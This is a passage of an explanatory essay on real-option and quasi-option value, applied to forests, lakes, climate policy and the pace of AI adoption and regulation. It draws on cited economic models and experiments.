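Real-options theory and the environmental theory of Arrow, Fisher and Henry both attach a value to waiting. Fisher equated the two values, hoping to let environmental economists borrow from the much larger literature on financial options. In 2005 Mensink and Requate showed that the two values are equal only in special cases. Fisher conceded the point that year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

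Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference. Quasi-option value takes the decision to wait as given, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is what a planner gains from being free to wait and learn, compared with having to choose between now and never. It therefore takes account of what the planner loses by waiting. Mensink and Requate's equation connects them:

Dixit–Pindyck value = quasi-option value + pure postponement value.

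The pure postponement value is what the planner would gain or lose by waiting if no news were coming. In the forest example it is 50 − 60 = −10. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 20 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 10. In Pindyck's factory example, the pure postponement value is about −$27, the quasi-option value is $114 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is $86. In Bernanke's rule, the expected mistake that the firm avoids is the quasi-option value, $114, and the cost of delay is the pure postponement value with its sign reversed, about $27.

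Pure postponement value is positive when a project will be worth more later and the planner would delay it even without expecting news, as in the first row of the table of thresholds. The Dixit–Pindyck value is then larger than quasi-option value.

The equation holds under two conditions. A planner who expects news must prefer to wait, and a planner who has to choose between now and never must prefer to act now. If the chance of a valuable forest is only 0.1, the first condition fails. The equation would give 5 − 10 = −5, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because the planner doesn't have to wait and so the option to wait can't have a negative value. Traeger gives a longer formula that also covers cases where the conditions fail.

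Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value both lead to the right decision if the planner uses them properly. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and has an even chance of producing 4 or nothing, so its net present value is 1. If a delay shrinks both the cost and the benefits to 90 percent of their present worth, quasi-option value is 0.45. A delay without new information would lose 0.1, so the planner gains 0.35 by waiting. If a delay shrinks them to 50 percent, quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.25, but a delay without new information would lose 0.5, so the planner should act at once. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value always means that waiting is better, because it already includes the loss from delay.

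For this reason Traeger regards the Dixit–Pindyck value as the simpler decision rule, but thinks quasi-option value gives people more information about the trade-off. The 2015 finance paper goes further and finds only limited use for quasi-option value in applied work. In a crisis the separate figures seem worth having, because the value of expected news and the cost of delay can change independently, and different people often know about each.

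### Do people decide this way?

Mines and oil wells are good test cases because the money spent on them is sunk and the minerals can stay in the ground. In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre studied Canadian copper mines' decisions to invest in capacity. They calculated what the option to invest was worth in the conditions of the time and compared the theory's predictions with what the mines did. The test rejected the ordinary net-present-value rule, while the option model satisfactorily explained how much the mines invested and when.

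Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, used detailed data on oil drilling in Texas to study how companies responded to changes in uncertainty. Past price swings are a poor measure of what a company expects, so Kellogg used the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect how volatile traders think the oil price will be. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, and the size of the response matched what the theory prescribes. Kellogg also estimated that a company would lose a significant amount of money by ignoring changes in expected volatility.

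*Real Option Exercise*, a study of when firms develop their natural gas reserves, finds that the decision depends on the volatility of gas prices, as the theory predicts. But firms also depart from the standard models systematically, and by enough to matter economically.

A weakness of field studies is that the researcher can't observe the best threshold and has to estimate it. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets it. In *Learning to Wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) had people decide when to pay a fixed cost *C* for an opportunity whose value moved at random, as in McDonald and Siegel's model. The opportunity could also expire. The best policy was to invest when the value first reached (1 + *w*)*C*, where the premium *w* depended on the value's drift and volatility and on the risk of expiry. A premium of 1 means investing when the value reaches twice the cost.

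The experiment by Oprea and colleagues had one treatment with a low premium, two with medium premiums and one with a high premium. With the low premium, subjects invested on average at close to the best values. Subjects in the other three treatments invested too early, though they waited for higher values when the best premium was higher. With practice, their choices had moved towards the best policy by the last block of 20 periods.

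People make a different mistake when they can buy information. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let subjects either choose immediately between options of uncertain value or wait to gather more information. Subjects gathered too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap. These errors cost them 10 to 25 percent of what they could have earned.

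Rauchs and Willinger found experimental support for Henry's irreversibility effect, but they tested only the predicted direction of the effect. Subjects first made a choice presented as a portfolio decision, which determined how flexible they would be in a later investment decision. The experimenters varied how much information subjects could expect to receive between the two decisions. In a companion paper, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) made no specific assumptions about how subjects reach decisions. They suggest that the effect also occurs among people who do not maximize expected utility, the standard assumption in economic theory.

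Option value can appear even in experiments unrelated to investment. Corrigan (2004), in *Is the Experimental Auction a Dynamic Market?*, found that people's bids for goods in a laboratory auction depended on how hard it would be to delay or reverse a purchase elsewhere, as real-options theory predicts.

These tests can't show that anyone ought to follow the threshold rule, which is derived from the model's assumptions and the aim of getting the best expected result. If all copper mine owners had ignored the rule, the theory would have described their behavior badly, but its advice would have been the same and they would have lost money by not taking it. The rule's success in Texas also doesn't show that its assumptions fit a canal through the Everglades. Unlike the canal's planners, an oil company makes the same kind of decision many times and can look up the expected volatility of oil prices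 in a market.

Experiments point to two errors a planner should guard against. The subjects of Oprea and colleagues had many rounds to learn, and they committed too early when the best premium was medium or high. Someone who faces an irreversible decision only once gets no practice and may well be tempted to act too soon. But Descamps and colleagues found that people also hold out for more information when it costs more than it is worth. Telling planners to be more patient would correct the first error but worsen the second, so a planner has to estimate what delay costs and what it is likely to reveal.

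## When is waiting the wrong choice?

Waiting is the wrong choice when the information gained is worth less than the delay costs. It can also be wrong when only acting would reveal the information, or when the effects of doing nothing are hard to undo. In the forest example, developing now is worth 60 and waiting for conclusive information is worth 70, so a modest change in the assumptions reverses the decision.

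### News that may not come

Suppose the truth about the forest emerges before the later decision only with probability λ. If it does, waiting is worth 70. If it does not, the planner has to rely on averages and develops late, for 50. Waiting is then worth

70λ + 50(1 − λ) = 50 + 20λ,

which exceeds 60 only if λ is more than one half. An even chance of learning the truth is worth exactly as much here as a survey that is sure to arrive but gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time.

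If the news is certain to arrive but waiting costs an extra 15, perhaps because the region urgently needs the income, the value of waiting falls from 70 to 55 and the planner should develop now. More generally, if the extra cost is *c*, the planner should wait only if 20λ is more than 10 + *c*, where the 10 is the early income that waiting always gives up. The limit on *c* is therefore 10 when news is certain, 5 when the chance of news is three in four, and zero when the chance is even.

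Research can take longer than expected to reduce uncertainty. *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck, 2020) gives the example of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, put the most likely range at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Uncertainty about the figure grew between the panel's 2007 and 2014 reports, despite seven more years of research. The panel did not narrow the likely range until 2021, when it put it at 2.5 to 4°C.

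Waiting can be worthwhile even if uncertainty about the future doesn't shrink, as long as people will learn something before their next decision that could change it. Pindyck compares the climate to the price of oil. Nobody knows what oil will cost in five years. By then everyone will know that price, but the following five years will be just as uncertain. An oil company can still gain by waiting, because the price it learns affects whether it should drill.

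### When uncertainty makes delay more expensive

Bernanke's bad news principle assumes that the cost of delay is known. When a harm gets disproportionately worse as it grows, uncertainty raises the expected cost of leaving it alone. Pindyck illustrates this with an invented formula in which warming of *T* degrees reduces GDP by the fraction 1 − 1/(1 + 0.01*T*²). The expected warming is 2°C in every row below, but the expected loss more than doubles.

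| Possible warming | Expected loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2°C for certain | 4% |
| 4°C or none, at even odds | 7% |
| 8°C with a 25% chance, otherwise none | 10% |

A risk-neutral country in the last row should be willing to give up as much as 10 percent of GDP to remove the risk, and a risk-averse one should be willing to give up more. Pindyck calls this the insurance value of early action. Unlike quasi-option value, it exists even if nobody will ever learn anything new. *CO2 as a Risky Asset*, which applies methods from finance to climate policy, similarly finds that the risk of high long-term damage justifies strict cuts in the near term.

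Not knowing how bad the harm will be is a reason to wait if we will find out soon and the harm in the meantime is small, but it is a reason to act if the answer is far off and the worst cases are much worse than the average.

### News that comes only from acting

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns about the forest by leaving it alone. Suppose instead that the planner can discover its value only by clearing part of it, that a tenth is enough, and that each tenth contributes equally to the forest's value. The cleared tenth is worth 6, a tenth of the 60 from immediate development. The planner decides about the rest after hearing the news, so the rest is worth nine tenths of 70, or 63. The trial is therefore worth 69, compared with 60 for developing everything at once and only 50 for waiting, because no news will come.

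The trial works because it leaves most of the forest intact. If a rare animal needs the whole forest, clearing a tenth may wipe it out before the planner learns enough to save it. The trial is then as irreversible as full development. A trial can also be too small to provide any information, or so unlike the full project that its results do not apply.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a company considering whether to adopt AI: install a full system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A pilot costs money and earns nothing at first, but it builds skills that make a later system more profitable. In Tewari's model, the pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost. More uncertainty about future technology raises the value of both waiting and the pilot, but doesn't change the value of full installation.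 Uncertainty is therefore a reason against installing the full system now, but it doesn't determine whether the company should run a pilot or wait.

*Optimal learning on climate change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) argues that even climate sceptics should want lower emissions because of what we would learn from them. A cut in emissions is partly an experiment, since the way temperatures respond is evidence about what drives them.

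### When doing nothing is the irreversible step

A planner who does nothing in the forest keeps every choice open, but doing nothing about a polluted lake can make the damage permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe how sewage feeds algae, which crowd out trout and other desirable fish. Diverting the sewage does not restore the lake immediately, because the algae have absorbed the nutrients and release them again when they die and sink. Meanwhile, another species may take the trout's place in the food chain, so that the trout never return even after the water is clean.

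An authority that wants to keep its options open while it studies the lake has a reason to stop the pollution now. If it later learns that people care little about trout, it can let the pollution resume. But if it lets the pollution continue and the trout disappear, it will be too late to save them when it learns that people valued them.

Fisher and Hanemann give a formula that covers both cases. Let 1 stand for acting now and 0 for holding back. As before, V̂ is the value of a plan that uses later news and V∗ the value of one that ignores it. An analyst who has worked with averages should add this correction to the case for acting:

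[V̂(1) − V∗(1)] − [V̂(0) − V∗(0)].

The first bracket is the value of the news to someone who has acted, and the second is its value to someone who has held back. In the original forest example, the news is worth 0 after development and 20 before it, so the correction is −20. In the lake example, the news is worth more to an authority that has already stopped the pollution, so the correction is positive.

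Suppose, however, that stopping the pollution requires an expensive treatment plant. If the authority builds it and then learns that the trout don't matter, it can save only the running costs. The first bracket shrinks, and the correction may change sign. When both acting and holding back are hard to undo, the planner cannot choose between them on the basis of irreversibility alone.

### Climate policy, where both sides are irreversible

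Both delaying and making cuts in greenhouse gas emissions can have irreversible consequences. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) cites an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for several thousand years, which favours early cuts. But a country that replaces working power stations with cleaner ones cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) calls the permanent damage that early action avoids a "sunk benefit", to be weighed against the sunk cost.

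Pindyck's 2020 paper gives an invented example with two decisions 40 years apart. At each, the world can spend 6 percent of GDP to cut emissions by 80 percent, from 10 units to 2. Carbon dioxide is equally likely to prove harmless or to do serious damage, and people will find out which before the second decision. The expected losses in the table include damage and any later spending on cuts, but not the cost of the early cuts.

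| | Half the gas disappears in 40 years | None disappears | None disappears, and cuts cost 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without early cuts | 11.5% | 16% | 17% |
| Expected loss with early cuts | 7% | 8.5% | 9% |
| Saving from early cuts | 4.5% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Cost of early cuts | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Better choice | Wait | Act now | Either |

The world should wait if half the gas disappears and act if none does. If the cost of cuts rises to 8 percent, waiting and acting are equally good.

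Learning explains little of these results, however. If people were never going to find out whether the gas was harmful, early cuts would still save 4.5 percent of GDP in the first case and about 7.4 percent in the second. The best first choice is therefore the same whether or not people expect to learn more. The example shows that early cuts are more valuable when pollution lasts a long time, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also show.

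Pindyck's 1998 model separates the two effects more clearly. The damage from each unit of pollution changes randomly over time, as the value of the project does in McDonald and Siegel's model, and a government can pay a one-time sunk cost to end all emissions. Uncertainty multiplies the level of damage at which the government should act by a factor like the one in the threshold formula. The factor is again 2 if the discount rate is 4 percent, volatility is 20 percent and damage has no trend.

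The persistence of the pollutant affects only the ordinary trigger, the level of damage at which the government should act when there is no uncertainty. At the same discount rate, the ordinary trigger for a permanent pollutant is half that for one that decays by 4 percent a year. Uncertainty doubles the trigger in this example, so a permanent pollutant with uncertain damage has the same trigger as a decaying one whose damage is known. Carbon dioxide is close to the permanent case, since Pindyck puts its decay at 0.25 to 0.5 percent a year. Persistence affects only the ordinary trigger because the model makes damage proportional to the amount of pollution, so gas already in the air does not change the value of a further cut.

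### What the climate models found

Measuring the effect of learning means comparing the best first step with and without the prospect of new information. Kolstad (1996) analysed this theoretically in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Someone who expects to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid irreversible damage, or invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting capital. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, reports Kolstad's conclusion that either effect can dominate. Which one does depends on how quickly the gas decays, how quickly the equipment wears out and how much damage people expect.

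Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) uses a simulation based on DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the world economy. Sunk capital significantly changed the best policy, favouring less investment at first, while the build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect.

Fisher explains why the irreversibility of emissions has no effect in Kolstad's simulation. If the world cuts too little now, it can make up for this by cutting somewhat more later. Emissions can't fall below zero, so nobody can take back what is already in the air, but in none of Kolstad's scenarios would a planner later want to. An irreversible act destroys a valuable option only if there is some chance that people will want to undo it.

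In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) derived a condition under which the prospect of learning more calls for lower emissions today. In Fisher's account, it is enough that a planner who expected to learn nothing new would already want to cut later emissions to zero. Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical model of warming. The working-paper version concludes that, for most of the values they tried, the world should instead cut emissions less today if it expects to learn more about the damage. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) sets a weaker requirement for early action. It finds that the irreversibility of climate change adds to the value of acting early as long as there is some chance of reaching the zero-emissions limit.

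The simulations' results also depend on how they model the climate. Fisher points out that the early version of DICE let carbon dioxide return to its current level within a few hundred years. He cites a calculation that allows for the slow mixing of surface and deep ocean water, in which the concentration is still more than twice that level after a thousand years. Nordhaus later revised the model in response to this criticism.

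The models of Kolstad and of Ulph and Ulph also treat the chance of a catastrophe as something that policy can't change. Narain and Fisher let that chance rise with the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, as it might for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise sea levels by five or six metres. In their simulations, the irreversibility of greenhouse gas accumulation mattered more than the irreversibility of capital investment, contrary to the earlier results. Early investment in their model both prepares for bad news and makes the catastrophe less likely. Fisher reports that it is then no longer clear whether sunk costs call for less early investment. But later calculations with the same features again found that sunk capital had a much larger effect than gas accumulation.

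The models disagree about which irreversibility is stronger, and sometimes even about whether one of them favours acting or waiting. According to Narain and Fisher, Ulph and Ulph found that the irreversible accumulation of the gas may leave the best level of emissions today unchanged or even raise it. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) still describes the combined effect of the two irreversibilities as ambiguous. An option value argument for waiting on climate policy, or for acting, therefore depends on particular assumptions about decay, sunk costs and catastrophe.

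A government may be able to choose a policy that is easier to undo. Kolstad's simulation in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is more flexible. A temporary tax would start reducing emissions without committing the country to decades of the same policy.

### Epstein's condition

Ulph and Ulph needed their own condition because the standard one did not apply. When people choose how much to commit, and the benefit of each additional unit varies, the prospect of better information can in principle justify a larger commitment today. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a test for when it does, which Narain and colleagues restate.

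Let *x* be the amount committed now and *π* the probabilities that the planner will assign to the possible states of the world after hearing the news. *J*(*x*, *π*) is the best expected later benefit, given both. Its slope, *J*ₓ(*x*, *π*), is the extra later benefit from committing slightly more now, and may be negative. Epstein's condition is:

- If *J*ₓ(*x*, *π*) is concave in *π*, better information never raises the best *x*.
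- If *J*ₓ(*x*, *π*) is convex in *π*, better information never lowers it.

The average of a concave function over several points is never more than its value at the average point, and the reverse holds for a convex function. Better information spreads out the beliefs the planner may end up with but doesn't change their average. If the benefit of committing slightly more is a concave function of these beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average, so the planner commits less.

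The forest example passes the test. Let *π* be the probability that the forest is valuable and *x* the share developed now. Developing slightly more land adds later benefits at a rate of 50 but gives up the larger of 50 and 100*π*, because the planner could otherwise have chosen the land's use later. The slope of later benefits in *x* is therefore the lower of 0 and 50 − 100*π*, which is concave in *π*. Without news, *π* stays at 0.4 and the slope is 0. With certain news, the slope is −50 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, an average of −20. This is the quasi-option value of 20, expressed as a charge on development.

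Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so if the slope is neither concave nor convex, the irreversibility effect may or may not hold. Ulph and Ulph show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither half of the condition.

Epstein's own example of a failure concerns saving. Suppose someone has $100 to spend over three periods, and spending *c* dollars in a period gives them satisfaction of −1/*c*, so they strongly dislike uneven spending. Money saved in the first period keeps its value. Money saved in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal odds. The best amount to save in the first period is $71.08 if they will learn the return only after deciding how much to save in the second, and $70.34 if they will learn it before.

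Saving is the flexible choice here, because spent money is gone. But the prospect of better information leads to more spending now. Someone who knows the return can divide the remaining money better between the last two periods, so they need to set slightly less aside. The difference is less than a dollar even with these extreme returns.

Narain and colleagues regard this as a special case. In their simulations, the effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift spending between periods; strong risk aversion alone did not make it fail. The saving problem does not arise when benefits simply add up over time, as most cost-benefit analyses assume. They found one other real failure in the literature, which requires a benefit that rises, dips and rises again as the planner increases an activity.

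Epstein had also concluded that the effect fails whenever an early choice directly changes later benefits. His example was a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after learning the price of its product. The prospect of learning can lead the firm to buy fewer or more machines, depending on the technology. Narain and colleagues reply that the technology also determines whether having few or many machines gives the firm more flexibility. A firm with few machines can produce the widest range of output if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise it needs many machines to do so. In both cases the firm moves towards the more flexible position, so the effect holds.

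This reply depends on measuring flexibility by the range of output. That is reasonable for a firm, but a planner has to work out which position is more flexible before the effect can help, and it is not always the one that involves buying less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, and it adds a more direct test, under which the effect holds if information is worth more to people in more flexible positions.

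### Is there really an option?

All these models assume that the planner will be able to act later and will actually decide. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, scholars of business strategy, warned in 2004 that not every decision made in stages is a real option. Their criteria, as Tewari summarizes them, are a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss, and a meaningful decision about whether to use the right.

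A call option on a share meets all three conditions. The contract guarantees the right to buy, the holder can lose no more than the price of the option, and the expiry date forces a decision. A government that postpones a carbon tax may meet none of them. Its successors may lack the votes to pass the tax, even if the evidence for it becomes overwhelming. If more greenhouse gas in the air makes the collapse of an ice sheet more likely, the loss from waiting has no fixed limit. And since the chance to pass a tax has no expiry date, ministers can call for more evidence every year without ever deciding. Before postponing the tax, they could set a date for the vote or a measured level of warming that would trigger it.

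## Does option value favour slowing AI or leaving it alone?

Economists who apply the theory to AI give opposite advice, largely because they disagree about how people will find out whether AI is harmful. If people can find out just by waiting, a slow start is best, but if they can find out only by using AI, a government may do better to speed up adoption. Outside economics, people more often argue over whether the irreversible act is spreading the technology or passing laws to restrain it.

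### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may prove to have harmful uses. They call the arrival of that harm a disaster. It damages every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. For example, language models may be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

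Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate *h* per year, so each quiet year makes people more confident that none is coming. The odds of a disaster (the probability that one is coming divided by the probability that none is) are multiplied by e^(−*h*) each year. If the probability starts at 20 percent and *h* is 5 percent per year, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40.

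In the simplest version, a planner should use the new technology in a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μ·h·s·[Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)·Q_N/(r − g_N)].

Here Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of these outputs. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and *s* is the chance that a disaster leaves the sector unable to switch back. *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of Q_N, and *r* is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and prevents the sector from switching back, multiplied by what the sector would then lose permanently.

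Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a discount rate of 4 percent, an old technology that grows by 2 percent a year, and damage that ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Half the sectors that use the new technology when disaster strikes are trapped. With these figures, the formula gives the following shares of the economy that should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has happened yet:

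| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Surprisingly, after the early years it is slower for the technology that grows faster, because damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss that starts at $1 a year is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Being trapped therefore costs far more with the faster-growing technology, while a year's delay still gives up only one year's gain.

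The timetable is long partly because of the numbers chosen. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, and after 20 years the slower version is only about 13 percent more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right values are hugely uncertain.

The prospect of learning matters less than one might expect. Until a disaster strikes, every sector can switch back freely, so adopting the technology this year limits next year's choices only if the disaster comes in between. The rule therefore uses only today's probability, and a planner who knows that the probability will be lower next year has no extra reason to hold back now. By staying out, the planner keeps the freedom to avoid the technology if the bad news arrives this year.

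Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use it. A separate tax for each sector would correct both errors, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A cruder policy would ban the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do most harm, and let the others decide when to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation if every firm bears less than the full damage.

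### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster follows the same schedule whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only through use. Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful and a share *x* of the economy adopts it in the first period, people discover the harm before the second with probability *x*.

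Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but does damage of 30 in each if AI is harmful, with no discounting. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, the expected damage is 10.5, so adoption has an expected loss of 0.5 per period. A planner who will learn nothing should not adopt AI. But if the planner can withdraw AI after a bad first period, full adoption has an expected value of −0.5 + 0.65 × 10 = 6 over two periods. The small expected loss in the first period is worth accepting because that period shows whether AI is harmful.

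If nobody can withdraw AI once it is adopted, full adoption is worth −1, because the loss continues for both periods. Adopting AI in a little under half of the economy is worth about +1, because there is a nearly 50% chance of discovering any harm while the rest of the economy can still avoid it.

The next table shows the best share to adopt in the first period. In the last column, laboratory tests settle the question before the second period, no matter how few people use AI.

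| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 58% | None |
| 35% | None | All | 46% | None |

At 30 percent, a planner who expects no news adopts AI everywhere, while one who can learn only through use holds back somewhat. At 35 percent, a planner who expects no news does not adopt it, and the prospect of learning is a reason to start. The combination of irreversibility and learning therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious but can lead a pessimistic one to adopt sooner. The advice is simply to wait only in the last column. "Lab learning" is Gans's term for what Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

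Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which depend on how people respond to AI. Laboratory tests might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not what schools and students will do about it over several years. They are more useful for finding out whether a model can help someone attack a computer network. Learning through use also requires the first clear sign of danger to be a harm small enough for someone to react to, rather than a catastrophe.

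Gans adds that people can only switch away from a harmful AI design if they have an alternative. By the time a harm appears, one design may be so far ahead that the others no longer work well enough to replace it. Nuclear power is a precedent, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and later builders followed that choice. Public funding for less popular designs would keep alternatives available.

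### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by scaling it up, which is risky because nobody can scale it down again, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The firm that builds the technology knows at least as much as the regulator. It also has less reason than the regulator to be careful, because it gains more than its share if things go well or suffers less than society if they go badly.

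Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator revises every period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and knew only what it knows now. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and does as it likes. Since the cap limits how much the firm can add in each period, they call it an adaptive speed limit.

To see why the cap works, suppose society gains 10 from the next step if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous. The regulator should stop if the probability of danger is above 25 percent. The firm also gains 10 from a safe technology but bears only 5 of the loss from a dangerous one, so it stops only above 67 percent. If the firm stops before it reaches the cap, it must have seen evidence that would have stopped the regulator too. If it wants to continue when it thinks the probability of danger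 is 40 percent, the cap can stop it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the firm may learn and however little of the harm it bears. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, it goes up to the cap, and society gets what the regulator would have achieved alone. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm may have no private knowledge to use. If the firm knows more, it can use that knowledge only to go more slowly than the cap allows, which leaves society at least as well off.

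The second result concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A firm might stop early in the hope that the regulator will offer it better terms to continue. This tactic fails under the speed limit, because the regulator treats an early stop as bad news about the technology and so doesn't want to persuade the firm to continue. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator will never want to replace later.

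*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that a tax could leave society much worse off when a firm learns only by scaling up. The worst case for an ordinary tax is a pattern the paper calls weak optimism, in which each step that passes without a disaster makes the firm just confident enough to take the next one. If the technology is harmful, the firm pushes it too far, and society can end up worse off than if the firm had learned nothing. This pattern is plausible when harm comes all at once, as with a pandemic or a market crash, because nothing alarms anyone beforehand.

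The guarantee is weaker when the regulator knows little. Such a regulator will set the cap too low or too high, and in the worst case society will do no better under the speed limit than that regulator would do alone. The assumption that firms know more seems realistic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators, who had unusual access to the company, found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. The model also has only one firm and a regulator with full power over it, so it leaves out rivals in other countries.

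### Was the call for a pause premature?

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that, with hindsight, the call "seems premature". They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

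The lack of harm so far is weak evidence that no disaster is coming. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without a disaster lower the probability that one is coming from 20 percent to just under 18 percent. A stronger argument against a pause is that nobody could have studied the models of 2026 without building them, so a pause would have delayed that knowledge along with the benefits.

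Even so, hindsight can't show whether a pause was a good bet in 2023. The letter also called for labs and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules. Some of that work could have gone ahead without larger models, so the pause could have been useful even if people learned nothing new about the risk by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge this benefit of delay in another version of their model, where a dangerous technology may become safe over time, and find that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

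Their verdict on 2023 doesn't carry over to later proposals. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a test that OpenAI built from its own code, log-perplexity fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. When the technology improves faster, a regulator can learn less between one important step and the next, and each month of a pause would delay larger benefits.

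### Regulation as the irreversible act

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same theory to laws that would restrain AI, rather than to the spread of AI itself. A government that has not yet regulated holds a "regulatory real option", meaning it can act now or keep its authority for later, when it knows more. Passing a law uses up that option, so the law's benefits have to cover both its direct costs and the lost value of waiting. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that when technology moves faster than the law, governments should often wait and see where problems arise.

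Laws tend to last, and they fix definitions at a time when legislators know little. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

But the option to legislate later is worth little if legislators learn little by waiting or are unlikely to act on what they learn. They learn little about AI if companies have no duty to report what they find. And the same difficulty of passing laws that makes a bad law hard to repeal also makes a good one hard to pass in time. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

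On the harm from delay, Rinehart replies that the government isn't idle while it waits. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and similar documents already bear on AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls. This reply works well for fraud, discrimination and faulty products, where a court can compensate the victims afterwards, but poorly for harm that nobody can repair. For existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, Rinehart argues that detection is more important than prevention. Detection requires people with access to the models and the skill to test them, and a government has to hire these people in advance.

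Rinehart counts the value of new information to a legislature that has held back, which can use it to write a better law. Fisher and Hanemann's two-sided correction adds the value to a legislature that has acted, which can relax its law if AI proves safe. This second value may be small for a rigid statute but is large for a rule with an expiry date. Leaving AI alone also closes off choices if people cannot remove it from schools or recover a model that thieves have copied.

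### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share Rinehart's distrust of early rules but not the conclusion that governments can simply wait. They assume that within ten years AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can predict its risks or benefits well, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it. They also assume that preparing for this takes years, so governments that start only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

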